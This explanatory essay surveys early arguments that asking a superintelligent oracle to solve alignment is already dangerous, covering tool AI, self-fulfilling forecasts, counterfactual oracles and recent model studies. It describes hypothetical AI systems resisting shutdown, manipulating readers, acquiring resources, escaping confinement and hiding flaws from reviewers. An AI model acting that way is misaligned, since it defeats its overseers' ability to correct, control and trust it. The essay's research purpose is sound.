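# Early arguments that an AI able to do alignment research would already be dangerous (2008–2020)

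## What was the proposal, and what did its critics say?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. One old proposal for solving it is to build a machine much smarter than people and ask it for the solution. Between about 2008 and 2020, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and other writers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit, argued that a machine able to give a good answer would already be dangerous, so its makers would have to solve alignment before they could safely ask the machine for help.

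### Good's condition

The statistician I. J. Good published a version of the proposal before the institute existed, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, which Good defined as a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

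Later writers adopted Good's idea of an intelligence explosion but often dropped his proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. The philosopher David Chalmers, for example, credits Good in *The Singularity* with the basic argument for runaway machine intelligence. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that quotations usually stop just before the word "provided". He reads the missing half as an admission that people will not know how to control the machine and will have to learn it from the machine itself. If that is right, Good's proviso contains both the proposal and the main objection to it. The machine must already be docile before anyone can get its instructions for control or believe them, and Good does not explain in that sentence what would make it docile.

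Good himself seems never to have settled the matter. According to the timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), he wrote in 1959 that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined machines that would tackle the hardest problems of science and, with the right motivation, offer political and economic advice. He wanted only one of these "futuristic oracles" to exist in the end, controlled by the United Nations, and guessed that it would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had concluded that a power switch would not protect anyone, because the machine could recommend its own operators and later replace them with robots. He thought people would have to watch its "motivation" instead.

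Yet in 1982, as Muehlhauser also records, Good returned to the idea of asking the machine. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to solve the problems that designing an ethical machine seems to depend on, and Good did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to solve them. This is nearly the modern form of the proposal. In his last known comment on the subject, a 1998 biographical note that Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good wrote that "survival" in the opening line of his 1965 paper should perhaps read "extinction", since international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

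### Friendly AI, oracles, tools and agents

The later literature uses "superintelligence" for what Good called ultraintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for a very capable AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity, and until about 2015 most of this literature discussed alignment under that name. Yudkowsky (2008) set a high standard in *Dreams of Friendliness*, where he had in mind an AI that foresees the consequences of its actions and cares about them as its makers would.

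Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, used the enchanted broom from Disney's film *Fantasia* to explain why good goals don't simply come with intelligence. In his example, the broom is controlled by a program that gives a high score to outcomes in which a cauldron is full of water, and looks for actions that maximize the expected score. Even this seemingly modest task gives the program a reason to keep fetching water, because when it is 99.9 percent sure the cauldron is full, it can still raise the expected score slightly by using spare resources to become surer. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching the broom off, since that would lower the expected score. The program follows its code throughout, but the score leaves out nearly everything else its maker cares about, such as a dry floor.

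Soares also separated what a system knows from what it pursues. A very capable AI may learn a great deal about human language and wishes, and use all of it to pursue the objective it already has. So an AI could write an excellent paper on alignment without being aligned, just as a fraudster can understand accounting rules very well.

The broom is an agent, meaning that it chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. An oracle is an AI built only to answer questions. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the simplest case for an oracle in a discussion with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. He argued that a computer that can calculate how the world would respond to different actions could just as well report the result as act on it (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, edited transcript). A year later Karnofsky made the idea more precise and called it tool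 AI, meaning an AI that computes and displays options and leaves every action to people. He used Google Maps as his model, in a passage reposted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

An oracle and a tool can look the same to a user, but in Yudkowsky's usage an oracle has the goal of answering questions, whereas Karnofsky's tool is supposed to have no goal. In his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) defended the institute for not having discussed tools by saying that they had not been the obvious answer for Good either, nor for Marvin Minsky or John McCarthy, two founders of AI research. He has a point about tools in Karnofsky's strict sense, because Good expected his oracles to improve themselves. But Good had published the wider idea of asking the machine at least three times by 1982.

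Much of the argument also depends on the term "optimization process", which means anything that reliably finds rare outcomes ranking high by some criterion, whether or not it has desires. Natural selection and chess programs are both examples. Yudkowsky used the term to avoid the picture of a little person inside the computer who either wants things or does not.

### The institute and its critics

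Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It took its present name in January 2013. MIRI (2013) said the change was meant to avoid brand confusion with Singularity University, which had just acquired MIRI's conference, the Singularity Summit. That same year, MIRI shifted its work from public outreach towards the mathematics of Friendly AI, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

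Yudkowsky was MIRI's best-known theorist and wrote most of the early texts on the question. Soares succeeded Luke Muehlhauser as executive director in 2015. The research team was very small given the scope of its claims, with only three people according to Soares (2015) in *MIRI's Approach*.

Some of the most persistent critics had close ties to MIRI. Paul Christiano, who later set out a programme for building trustworthy AI in small steps, was one of only four participants in the institute's first research workshop in November 2012, according to MIRI's March 2013 notice. Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had given MIRI over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum page. These people mostly agreed that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but disagreed about what work that called for. Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also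 took part in the 2011 conversation between Karnofsky and Tallinn, where he said that talk of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI was vague enough that the concepts might not apply at all to what actually happened.

### The argument in four premises

The case against asking the machine comes down to four claims:

1. An AI that can solve alignment must be a powerful optimization process.
2. Such a process is dangerous unless it is aligned, even if it only answers questions.
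3. People cannot verify its answer.
4. No weaker, narrower or gradually improved system avoids premises 1 to 3.

If all four hold, asking an advanced AI how to make advanced AI safe is about as risky as building one to act in the world.

This argument is a reconstruction, since no single text of the period states all four premises, and the writers who contributed to them were often answering different opponents. Most of premises 1 and 2 come from Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. He mainly argues there that superintelligent answers are a tiny fraction of all possible outputs, so any system that can find one must be searching with great power. Together, the two premises imply that the makers need an aligned AI before they can safely ask an AI how to align one.

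Premise 1 is much easier to believe if "solve alignment" means developing a complete theory than if it means developing a useful piece of one. Alignment research ranges from testing a fix for one model's fault to developing a theory that would hold for superintelligence. Yudkowsky had the latter in mind. He called it "FAI-complete", by analogy with "AI-complete" in computer science, meaning that nobody can do it without solving the whole Friendly AI problem.

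Premise 2 says that alignment is what would make the system safe. Tallinn told Karnofsky that the process of calculating an answer has to be safe, because a careless process might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce or check the answer. Karnofsky agreed that a purely reporting AI would be "an enormously dangerous entity", but because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, he worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about the machine acting on its own. Both sides could therefore call the system dangerous and still disagree about premise 2. Tallinn conceded part of this, writing that once the world had reached that situation, research on Friendliness would probably not help much.

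Premise 3 matters because, if people could tell sound answers from unsound ones, they might be able to confine an untrustworthy machine, discard its bad answers and keep the good ones, which would weaken the circularity. The clearest early denial that people can check the answers is in Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky, where an oracle recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer and nobody can confirm that the protein will fold as promised. Soares raised the same difficulty in a footnote to *MIRI's Approach*, where he remarked how hard it is to trust "an unreliable reasoner with the task of designing reliable reasoning".

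That leaves the lesser systems. Could people not use an AI too weak to be dangerous, or a specialist, or a series of machines each slightly better than the last? Tallinn's letters to Karnofsky contain an early attempt to close off these exits, at least for oracles. He distinguished oracles by how they stand to their own improvement:

- An oracle that cannot predict what changes to its own code would do is not really more powerful than its creators, and gives them no sudden leap in capability.
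- An oracle that can predict this, and makes the changes, sets off Good's explosion.
- An oracle that could improve itself but refrains is unstable, because anyone can connect it to a trivial "master" program that keeps asking for the next best step towards some goal and then carries it out.

This division does not amount to premise 4. An oracle no more powerful overall than its creators might still help them greatly with particular problems, a possibility Tallinn's first case leaves out. The premise also needs an assumption about how fast AI improves. If AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in a sudden takeoff, people have little time to use the intermediate machines. Soares expected large, rapid gains. His example was a company like Google buying a promising start-up and giving it huge amounts of computing power, so that problems that had looked ten years off now needed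 solving within one.

Karnofsky thought this was the weak point. In the part of his 2012 critique reposted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection*, he called a "discrete jump" unlikely and said nobody seemed to have argued for it in public. He thought specialised AI tools might well come first and improve people's ability to prepare so much that earlier theory would become useless. He had already told Tallinn that in any given field, including the study of intelligence itself, he expected a team of humans and computers to surpass human ability before a computer did so alone.

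The conclusion compares risks, and its defenders made concessions. Yudkowsky did not say that an oracle was impossible. In the comments under *Dreams of Friendliness*, he wrote that he re-examined the idea every year or so because the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it might be important, and that it should be called "Friendly Oracle AI", since its builders would still have to do all the theoretical work. Soares expected people to eventually delegate many technical problems to intelligent machines. He wanted to find the ones they could not safely delegate until they had solved them themselves, and he made this one of MIRI's three tests for choosing problems. The other two were whether mathematicians could make progress on a problem now and whether ordinary AI research was likely to solve it anyway.

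The dispute widened in later texts. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared oracles and tools with AIs that act in the world. Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's Capability Amplification Proposal* (2018) criticised the most developed plan for building trustworthy AI gradually. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very high capability could come from many specialised AI services without a single general agent.

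| Year | Text | Bearing on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Yudkowsky, *Dreams of Friendliness* | Premises 1 and 2, against oracles |
| 2011 | Karnofsky and Tallinn, conversation and letters | An AI that only reports; early reasoning towards premise 4 |
| 2012 | Karnofsky, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*; Yudkowsky, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* | The tool proposal, and premise 3 in answer to it |
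| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Oracles and tools beside AIs that act |
| 2015 | Soares, *MIRI's Approach* | Problems people must solve before they can delegate them |
| 2018 | Yudkowsky, *Challenges to Christiano's Capability Amplification Proposal* | Premise 4, against building up trust in small steps |
| 2019 | Drexler, *Reframing Superintelligence* | Against premise 4: specialised services in place of one agent |

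## Why would a machine that only answers questions be dangerous?

People who propose an oracle often say it would not need to be aligned, because it would have no goals and would just answer questions. Yudkowsky replies to them in the first half of *Dreams of Friendliness*.

### Answering as a search

Before an oracle prints an answer, it has to choose which lines of thought to follow, what it still needs to find out, and which of all possible texts to give. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 possible texts of a hundred characters, and almost none of them contains, say, a new and correct idea for treating a disease. Yudkowsky uses the term "optimization pressure" for what lets a machine reliably find one of the few good texts, and he measures it by how small a fraction of the possible texts are good. He doesn't mind if people avoid the word "goal", so long as they accept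 that this pressure has to be present and very strong.

A machine whose goal is to answer questions well will develop subgoals, because it will do better if it picks efficient methods, gathers missing information and improves its own code. More information or computing power nearly always helps, and both lie partly outside the machine, so it could seek them without any malice. This reasoning is behind Tallinn's fear that a careless oracle might turn the planet into computing hardware. Yudkowsky's example of a naive design going wrong is a universe filled with tiny users who ask tiny questions, because those are quick and easy to answer. He also points to natural selection, which optimized humans only for replication but produced creatures with their own drives, who have altered much of the Earth's land.

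Yudkowsky thinks people overlook what answering a question requires because it doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. Someone who hears "what time is it?" and says "7:30" isn't aware of wanting anything. Yet the reply depended on wanting to answer, a brain able to do so, a watch bought with money, and having learned in infancy to turn one's head. People use their own minds as a model for understanding others, so they imagine that a machine could also answer questions without any of the machinery behind the answers.

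This seems right about the psychology, but the narrow target is weaker evidence of danger than it may appear. A pocket calculator that multiplies two ten-digit numbers picks one result out of roughly 10^20, and nobody considers it dangerous. The calculator's designers fixed every step in advance, whereas Yudkowsky's oracle has to find its own methods for problems that its makers can't solve. Since the calculator's answer is also rare, any danger from the oracle has to come from how open-ended its search is.

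### The goal of having no effects

Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could be dangerous even if it could affect the world only by talking to people, because it could manipulate them. His imagined opponent then suggests putting the restriction into the machine's goal, so that it gets a score of minus infinity if it affects the world in any way other than by answering its programmers.

An agent that maximizes expected utility multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a good answer is worth 100, a poor one is worth 1, and any effect on things outside the computer carries an infinite penalty. When the machine thinks, electrons move through its transistors and its hard drive spins, and these movements have a tiny gravitational effect on things outside the computer. The penalty is therefore certain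 whatever the machine does, and both answers have an expected utility of minus infinity. Since all actions tie, the instruction to take the best one no longer determines what the machine does.

It doesn't help if the outside effect is possible but not certain. With a one-in-a-trillion chance of the penalty, the good answer's expected value is just under 100 plus a trillionth of minus infinity, which is still minus infinity, as it would be for any probability above zero.

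The opponent objects that such tiny effects shouldn't count. Yudkowsky answers that small disturbances in a chaotic system can grow into large ones, as in the story of the butterfly and the hurricane, so limiting the size of the immediate effect would not limit its consequences.

He admits that he picked a silly proposal, but says he had heard people make it. A finite penalty would fix the arithmetic. If an outside effect costs 1,000 and the good answer has a 1 percent chance of causing one, the answer's expected utility is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, and the machine can again compare that answer with others. But the designers then have to specify which effects count, over what period, and how bad each one is.

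Yudkowsky allows that someone might build an oracle, but holds that telling a machine to do nothing except answer its programmers' questions, in the way they meant them, is itself a hard Friendly AI problem. People use categories such as "programmer", "question" and "effect" to organise the world, and a superintelligence might organise it differently. The best oracle he could imagine would check the distant effects of its own answers and could refuse to answer.

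These arguments concern a machine that already ranks its actions by their results in the world. The infinite penalty should not persuade someone who doubts that an oracle must work that way.

### From better answers to a changed world

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised this doubt in the comments under *Dreams of Friendliness*. He described a machine that takes in data, updates a huge probability distribution, and halts. People could then look up how likely one event is given another. He called it a fancy version of GZIP, a common file-compression program, because good prediction and good compression are equivalent. The machine would not try to get more information or form subgoals. Legg saw the danger in what people did with the output, and in the temptation to modify the machine so that it collected its own data.

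Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligent predictor would have to search through possible programs for ones that fit its data. One of the best might be a self-improving, unfriendly AI, or a program that had taken over other computers through the predictor's internet connection. Legg said that his machine would use a simpler, fixed method and would not run arbitrary programs. Yudkowsky asked whether it could infer Newton's laws, and said that if it couldn't, it fell well short of what he meant by an oracle. Legg thought it might at least approximate their effect in its forecasts, and mentioned a financier who had made $3 billion in a year by having computers find statistical patterns in markets.

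Today's large language models only partly fit either side's picture. Their basic training searches a vast space of networks for one that predicts text well, which is closer to Yudkowsky's search through programs than to Legg's fixed method. But the resulting network produces text one piece at a time and takes no other action unless someone connects it to software that acts on what it writes.

Skalse (2019), in *Two Senses of "Optimizer"*, argued that the literature had been using "optimizer" for two different things. One is a system that solves an optimization problem, such as a program that finds the cheapest delivery schedule under given constraints. The other is a system that pushes its surroundings towards some state, as people do. Skalse compares a computer that solves such scheduling problems very fast with one that also tries to stop people from turning it off. The first computer may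 be the better solver, so the difference between them is not one of power.

Skalse thinks Yudkowsky blurs the two senses in parts of his essay, and that Bostrom does so more clearly in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom describes software that plans its own search for a solution and happens to find a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and eliminating anyone who might interrupt it. Skalse agrees that powerful software would organise its internal search cleverly, but he sees no argument for why it would then start acting on the world.

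Some commenters on Skalse's post tried to supply a mechanism. The simplest argument was that every computation physically affects its surroundings, so every optimizer of the first kind is also one of the second. This repeats the spinning hard drive example and fails for the reason Skalse gives: having effects is different from systematically steering towards a particular result. Another commenter imagined a machine that tries out programs to see which returns an answer soonest. The winner might be a program that uses the computer's wiring to send radio signals, breaks into a bank account through a nearby router and orders faster hardware. This story at least contains a mechanism, because the machine measures speed in the real world. The same commenter noted that the problem would go away if the machine compared programs by a fixed estimate of their speed instead.

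The most serious suggestion was that training can change a solver even if it never modifies itself. Training may adjust the solver many thousands of times, and if those adjustments favour systems that steer the world, the solver may become such a system by the end.

Whether that happens should depend on what the training rewards. *Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization* argues for optimism about language models, because any search inside them is probably for the word that best fits some criterion. It also predicts that oracles will be safe if they learn from fixed data and get no feedback from the effects of their answers. On this view, premise 2 requires both a powerful search and something that connects the machine's score to events outside it.

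### Predictions that change what they predict

A machine's answers can themselves affect the world. Levmore (2026) observes in *Capital Markets and Oracles* that markets may well respond to a forecaster whom everyone trusts, unlike icebergs, which do not respond to a captain's warning. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* calls a prophecy self-fulfilling if announcing it makes it more likely to come true, and self-refuting if announcing it makes it less likely.

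In his short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), MIRI researcher Abram Demski imagined a machine built to predict anything people ask. The worry is that a machine trained only for accuracy could come to favour forecasts that make themselves come true, even if nobody gave it the goal of influencing people.

An oracle can change the outcomes it predicts with little planning. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives an example in which investors and customers listen to an oracle's profit forecasts. Once a forecast is public, a company's profit is 70 percent of what it would have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 if the oracle announces 6. Suppose the operators correct the oracle after each miss by having it announce the last result. It announces 7.8 and the company earns 8.88, then it announces 8.88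 and the company earns about 9.53. This continues until forecast and profit agree at 10.5, so correcting the oracle's errors has led to a profit 75 percent higher than the company would have earned without a forecast.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a reply to Demski's story, argues that a machine could make self-fulfilling prophecies without being self-aware. It would only need to assume that there is a forecaster whose predictions always come true, and keep revising its account of the future until that account is consistent. A good track record would not reveal the problem. King and Mertens warn in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* that a run of true predictions makes a predictor seem trustworthy even when nobody knows why it succeeds.

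*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. If the oracle says 10 percent, investors stay away and 10 percent is correct. If it says 90 percent, the start-up attracts money and effort, and 90 percent is correct. Since either forecast would be accurate, whatever rule the oracle uses to choose between them also decides the founder's prospects. A capable system could in principle learn to use that choice for its own ends.

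Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy was the counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody would ever read the answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic scorer waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases people read the answer, but the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever it said. If F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer, the reward is

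R = I × −(F − o)²

where I is 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. The oracle can therefore earn a better score only in the hidden cases, where its answer cannot influence F. Its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads it, and manipulating readers gains it nothing.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the earnings of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero when the forecasts stayed hidden but, as one would expect, not when people saw them. For example, it kept forecasting 6 for a company that earned 7.8 once the forecast was seen. Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because it assumes that nobody reads it. People may still want such an answer as a warning, though. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone asking about future risks wants self-defeating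 predictions.

The design is based on Yudkowsky's assumption that the oracle pursues a goal, and is an attempt to specify a harmless one. It supports both his concession that an oracle may be possible and his warning that specifying one is hard. The scorer must be immune to manipulation. After a hidden answer, the operators must not ask a second oracle the same question, since the first might anticipate this. The question must also be one whose answer will become known without the oracle's help. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a medical treatment, which someone must test whenever the oracle's answer stays hidden. The equivalent for alignment would be to ask whether a proposed design for a superintelligence is safe, and then sometimes to build it without seeing the answer.

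Heitzig would still let the oracle's reports influence people, but would not let it choose which report to give. His oracle reports a range, which it computes by a fixed rule from how people would react to each possible report. In simple cases the range runs from what would happen if the oracle said nothing to the self-fulfilling value that repeated correction would reach. For the company above, the range would presumably be 6 to 10.5. The rule removes the oracle's discretion in theory, but somebody still has to train a system that follows it.

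### Can training leave the goals out?

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed body of data, without aiming at any effect those estimates might have. An earlier paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), had conceded that an AI that maximized the long-term accuracy of its predictions might try to make the world more predictable. The new design therefore forbids any training signal that depends on the effects of the system's own answers, including choosing between two versions by comparing their errors after release. When several forecasts would each come true if the system gave them, separate software picks one by rules that people can inspect.

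Bengio and colleagues reverse Yudkowsky's narrow-target argument. They argue that serious, sustained harm is the narrow target, because it would take many coordinated false answers, so a machine is unlikely to cause it unless something in training pushes it that way. They express this as an upper bound. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could raise this at most a hundredfold, the risk would be at most one in ten thousand.

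Those two figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, but Yudkowsky's subgoals are a reason to doubt that. If the methods that make a predictor accurate also tend to make it seek resources, training would raise the share of dangerous predictors without anyone rewarding harm. The paper doesn't rule out a hidden optimizer inside the network. It also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that people build on the predictor.

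Developers usually train chatbots further on people's approval of their answers, so existing chatbots are not predictors of this kind. The evidence on whether they have acquired goals in the process is mixed so far. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research in which larger models had more coherent preferences than smaller ones and were more opposed to changes in their values. This would support Yudkowsky if coherent preferences worked as goals.

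Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do better work for outcomes they prefer. They had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and fitted a ranking that predicted about 94 percent of further choices. Then they gave the models writing and translation tasks in an imaginary competition, where a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Blind judges, also language models, preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard raised the figure to 76.8 percent, so the models could do better work.

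One result points the other way. When winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the models' work to work done with no sponsor only 40.5 percent of the time, although nobody had asked the models to write worse. The most likely explanation is that training against harmful requests also affected the quality of the work. This falls short of a plan to change the world, but it shows that a disposition can affect an answer without the user requesting it.

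In another experiment, models chose their own goals in a learning task from cognitive science. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, found that most of the five models either kept exploiting one solution or did surprisingly badly, while people explored more widely. This is weak evidence for or against lasting goals in models, because the task told them to pick goals.

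A goal can also come from the user, and an oracle with no goals of its own would be less reassuring if a user could supply one in a sentence. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, goals that it could preserve only by doing harm. The more important the model rated the goal, the more it leaned towards the harmful option, and the more severe it rated the harm, the more it leaned towards refusing. Together, the two ratings explained over half of the variation in cases held back from the analysis. When the model had to discover the conflict by reading a simulated mailbox, it did harm less often, but mostly because it never reached a decision. The study tested a single model of modest size, and the model's goals came from the prompt.

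## Does asking for a safe design avoid the problem of building one?

If someone built an oracle, the most valuable question to ask it might be how to build an AI that nobody needs to confine. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky imagines someone asking an oracle, "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" He argues that an oracle able to answer correctly would be FAI-complete, meaning that its makers would already have had to do all the work of building a Friendly AI.

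### What a reduction shows

AI researchers call a task AI-complete if nobody could fully automate it without building a machine of general, human-level intelligence. Translation is a common example, because a program that translates novels well has to understand jokes, motives and family quarrels. The term imitates the language of complexity theory, which compares problems by reducing one to another. To reduce problem A to problem B is to show that anyone who can solve B can use that ability to solve A. Multiplication, for instance, reduces to squaring, because

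xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2

A person with a machine that can only square numbers can still use it to multiply, as long as they can add, subtract and halve by hand. To find 7 × 5, they use the machine to square 12 (7 + 5), 7 and 5, then calculate (144 − 49 − 25) / 2 = 35. A squaring machine therefore can't be much easier to build than a multiplying one.

Yudkowsky argued that if an oracle could correctly answer a question asking for the code of a Friendly AI, anyone who had the oracle could run that code and have a Friendly AI. Building the oracle therefore requires doing everything that building a Friendly AI requires. He thought the hard problem in proposals of this type is usually in the second step, where their inventors don't notice it.

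The reduction is sound, but it would work equally well for any hard question. An oracle that correctly names the cure for a disease is "cure-complete" in the same sense, yet its builders don't have to find the cure themselves. Similarly, chess programmers routinely lose to their own programs. A reduction compares the difficulty of two finished products, but it doesn't show how much of the work a machine can do or what people have to understand before it starts. To show that asking for a safe design is circular, Yudkowsky needs a reason why a machine can't do alignment work unless people have done it first, when this isn't true of medicine or chess.

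### Knowing what is right and caring about it

His reason is that an oracle needs two things to answer. It needs to know what people value, including things they would struggle to put into words, or it can't write the code. It also needs a motive to hand over that code rather than something else. "FAI-complete" can refer to either requirement.

Knowing people's values wouldn't give an AI a motive to act on them, just as understanding accounting rules didn't make Soares's fraudster honest. A well-motivated AI could also lack the knowledge it needs. A commenter under *The genie knows but doesn't care* mentions the doctors in Molière's plays, who probably meant well when they prescribed bloodletting. The commenter thinks an AI would need much more intelligence to make itself safe than to do harm. If so, some machines would be clever enough to be dangerous but not to answer Yudkowsky's question.

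Yudkowsky moves quickly between what an oracle knows and what motivates it. He asks whether the oracle thinks about the consequences of its answers, and then whether it cares about them as the questioner does. He also asks why an oracle that knows what people should ask would need people to ask it, and suggests that its makers might as well "unleash the should function". But a machine could predict which questions people would be glad to have asked without acting on that prediction. Its makers would have to find the part of the machine that represents "should" and connect it to the machine's choices, which is another engineering problem.

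Asking an oracle that knows what people value is dangerous only if the oracle also has an aim that a false answer would serve, and its training has left that aim in place. Neither condition follows from the reduction. But if both hold, code is about the worst thing people could request, because they intend to run the program and the oracle could write its own aim into it.

Defenders of the argument can reply that answering faithfully already requires the full set of human values. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a true oracle, one with goals, is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human ones, since even its answers could deeply affect the world. A commenter on *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI* was willing to consider using an oracle to help create a Friendly AI, but would not call the oracle safe unless it was already friendly.

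An oracle might be able to design a Friendly AI without being one itself. It could be like a court interpreter, who has to care about translating testimony correctly and understand a good deal about the people who give it, but doesn't have to care who wins the case. Yudkowsky's argument about human categories suggests that even the interpreter's goal is hard to specify for a machine, but it doesn't show that this is as hard as specifying everything people value.

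### Asking an AI to repair itself

Some people hoped that the AI would fix its own goals. In June 2011, LessWrong readers discussed asking an AI to make itself friendly, and one comment linked back to Yudkowsky's essay. A similar post, *The Backup Plan*, imagines that an AI called Alice comes across the idea of Friendly AI, and asks whether people could give Alice good reasons to become friendly. Whatever Alice wanted, proving that it was friendly would be useful in its early stages, because it could then operate openly without alarming anyone. The post admits that nobody can count on this. The incentive also weakens as Alice grows stronger, because an AI that no longer needs people's permission gains little from reassuring them.

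Timing is also a problem, because programmers write the first version of a self-improving AI when they know least about how to make it safe. They can instruct it to become Friendly once it is clever enough to work out what that means, but the first version must already contain something that distinguishes the intended meaning of "Friendly" from other possible meanings, and something that makes later versions act on it. If either is slightly wrong, a later version may fully understand what its makers wanted and have no reason to act on it.

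People can avoid part of this difficulty by asking an oracle to design a second machine. They then only need faithful answers from the oracle and don't have to know how to specify Friendliness for the second machine. So the 2008 argument is not logically circular. It becomes circular if faithful answers are as hard to obtain as Friendliness itself. Yudkowsky gives reasons to think they are, but doesn't show that one problem reduces to the other.

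### Code, lemmas and lists of flaws

In January 2012, *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* (Armstrong, 2012) passed on a request for suggestions from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. In the top-rated comment, a reader asked why the matter was so important, since an oracle that does no harm doesn't prevent someone else from building an AI that does. The commenter supposed the point might be to ask how to stop unfriendly AI or how to build a friendly one, in which case people should find out whether those questions, and any sub-questions, were safe to ask. A commenter on *How much friendliness is enough* similarly objected that an AI that merely doesn't kill anyone wouldn't help prevent the risk from unfriendly AIs.

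Some questions about alignment require far more of the oracle than others, and Yudkowsky chose the most demanding one, a request for the complete code of a good AI. To answer it, the oracle must know what people value, interpret the word "right" as they do, and report honestly to people who may be unable to check the result.

People could ask only for the proof of a lemma, a small theorem needed for a larger one, such as that programs of a certain kind never change their goal when they rewrite their own code. A machine could prove this without knowing that people exist. In *The Friendly AI Game*, a commenter called cousin_it proposed an AI built to assume that a particular mathematical structure is all there is. Kaj Sotala agreed that such a machine could be a very good theorem prover, but pointed out that it couldn't tell anyone what humanity wants, how to make a lot of money, or how to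 translate a book. cousin_it thought that this still left many useful things to ask.

The prover's motives also matter much less. In an October 2013 conversation with Muehlhauser, Karnofsky, Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (MIRI 2014), Yudkowsky said that for some parts of a Friendly AI he wouldn't care at all what produced a proof, as long as it wasn't a hostile superintelligence that could break out of its enclosure and destroy the rest of the system. He did not require the prover to share human values, but his exception is a large one, since a prover that strong is the danger described in premises 1 and 2.

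People who ask an AI to prove lemmas still have to state them. *So You Want to Save the World* warns that many of the field's problems had not yet been stated in precise mathematical terms, and that doing so is part of solving them. It also offers grounds for hope, since Kolmogorov and Solomonoff formalized the previously vague ideas of complexity and induction. People asking for lemmas must therefore still define "does the right thing" mathematically, and if they get it wrong, they will receive a valid proof of something they didn't want. For the same reason, the request isn't FAI-complete, since having a lemma prover doesn't by itself give anyone a Friendly AI.

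People could also ask an oracle to list the flaws in a design they already have. A reader of *Dreams of Friendliness* thought this was the only good reason to build a Friendly oracle. It could review the plans for a Friendly AI that acts freely. Some bugs that would ruin the acting AI might not do much harm in the oracle, so it could still report them.

A reviewer needs some knowledge of human values, though not all of it, because some flaws are flaws only by the standard of those values. Even a hostile reviewer, or one that misses other flaws, can help by pointing out a real one. But the absence of further criticism is evidence that a design is safe only if the reviewer is both competent and honest. If a design has ten fatal flaws and the reviewer reports nine, the makers may fix those nine and go ahead with more confidence than before.

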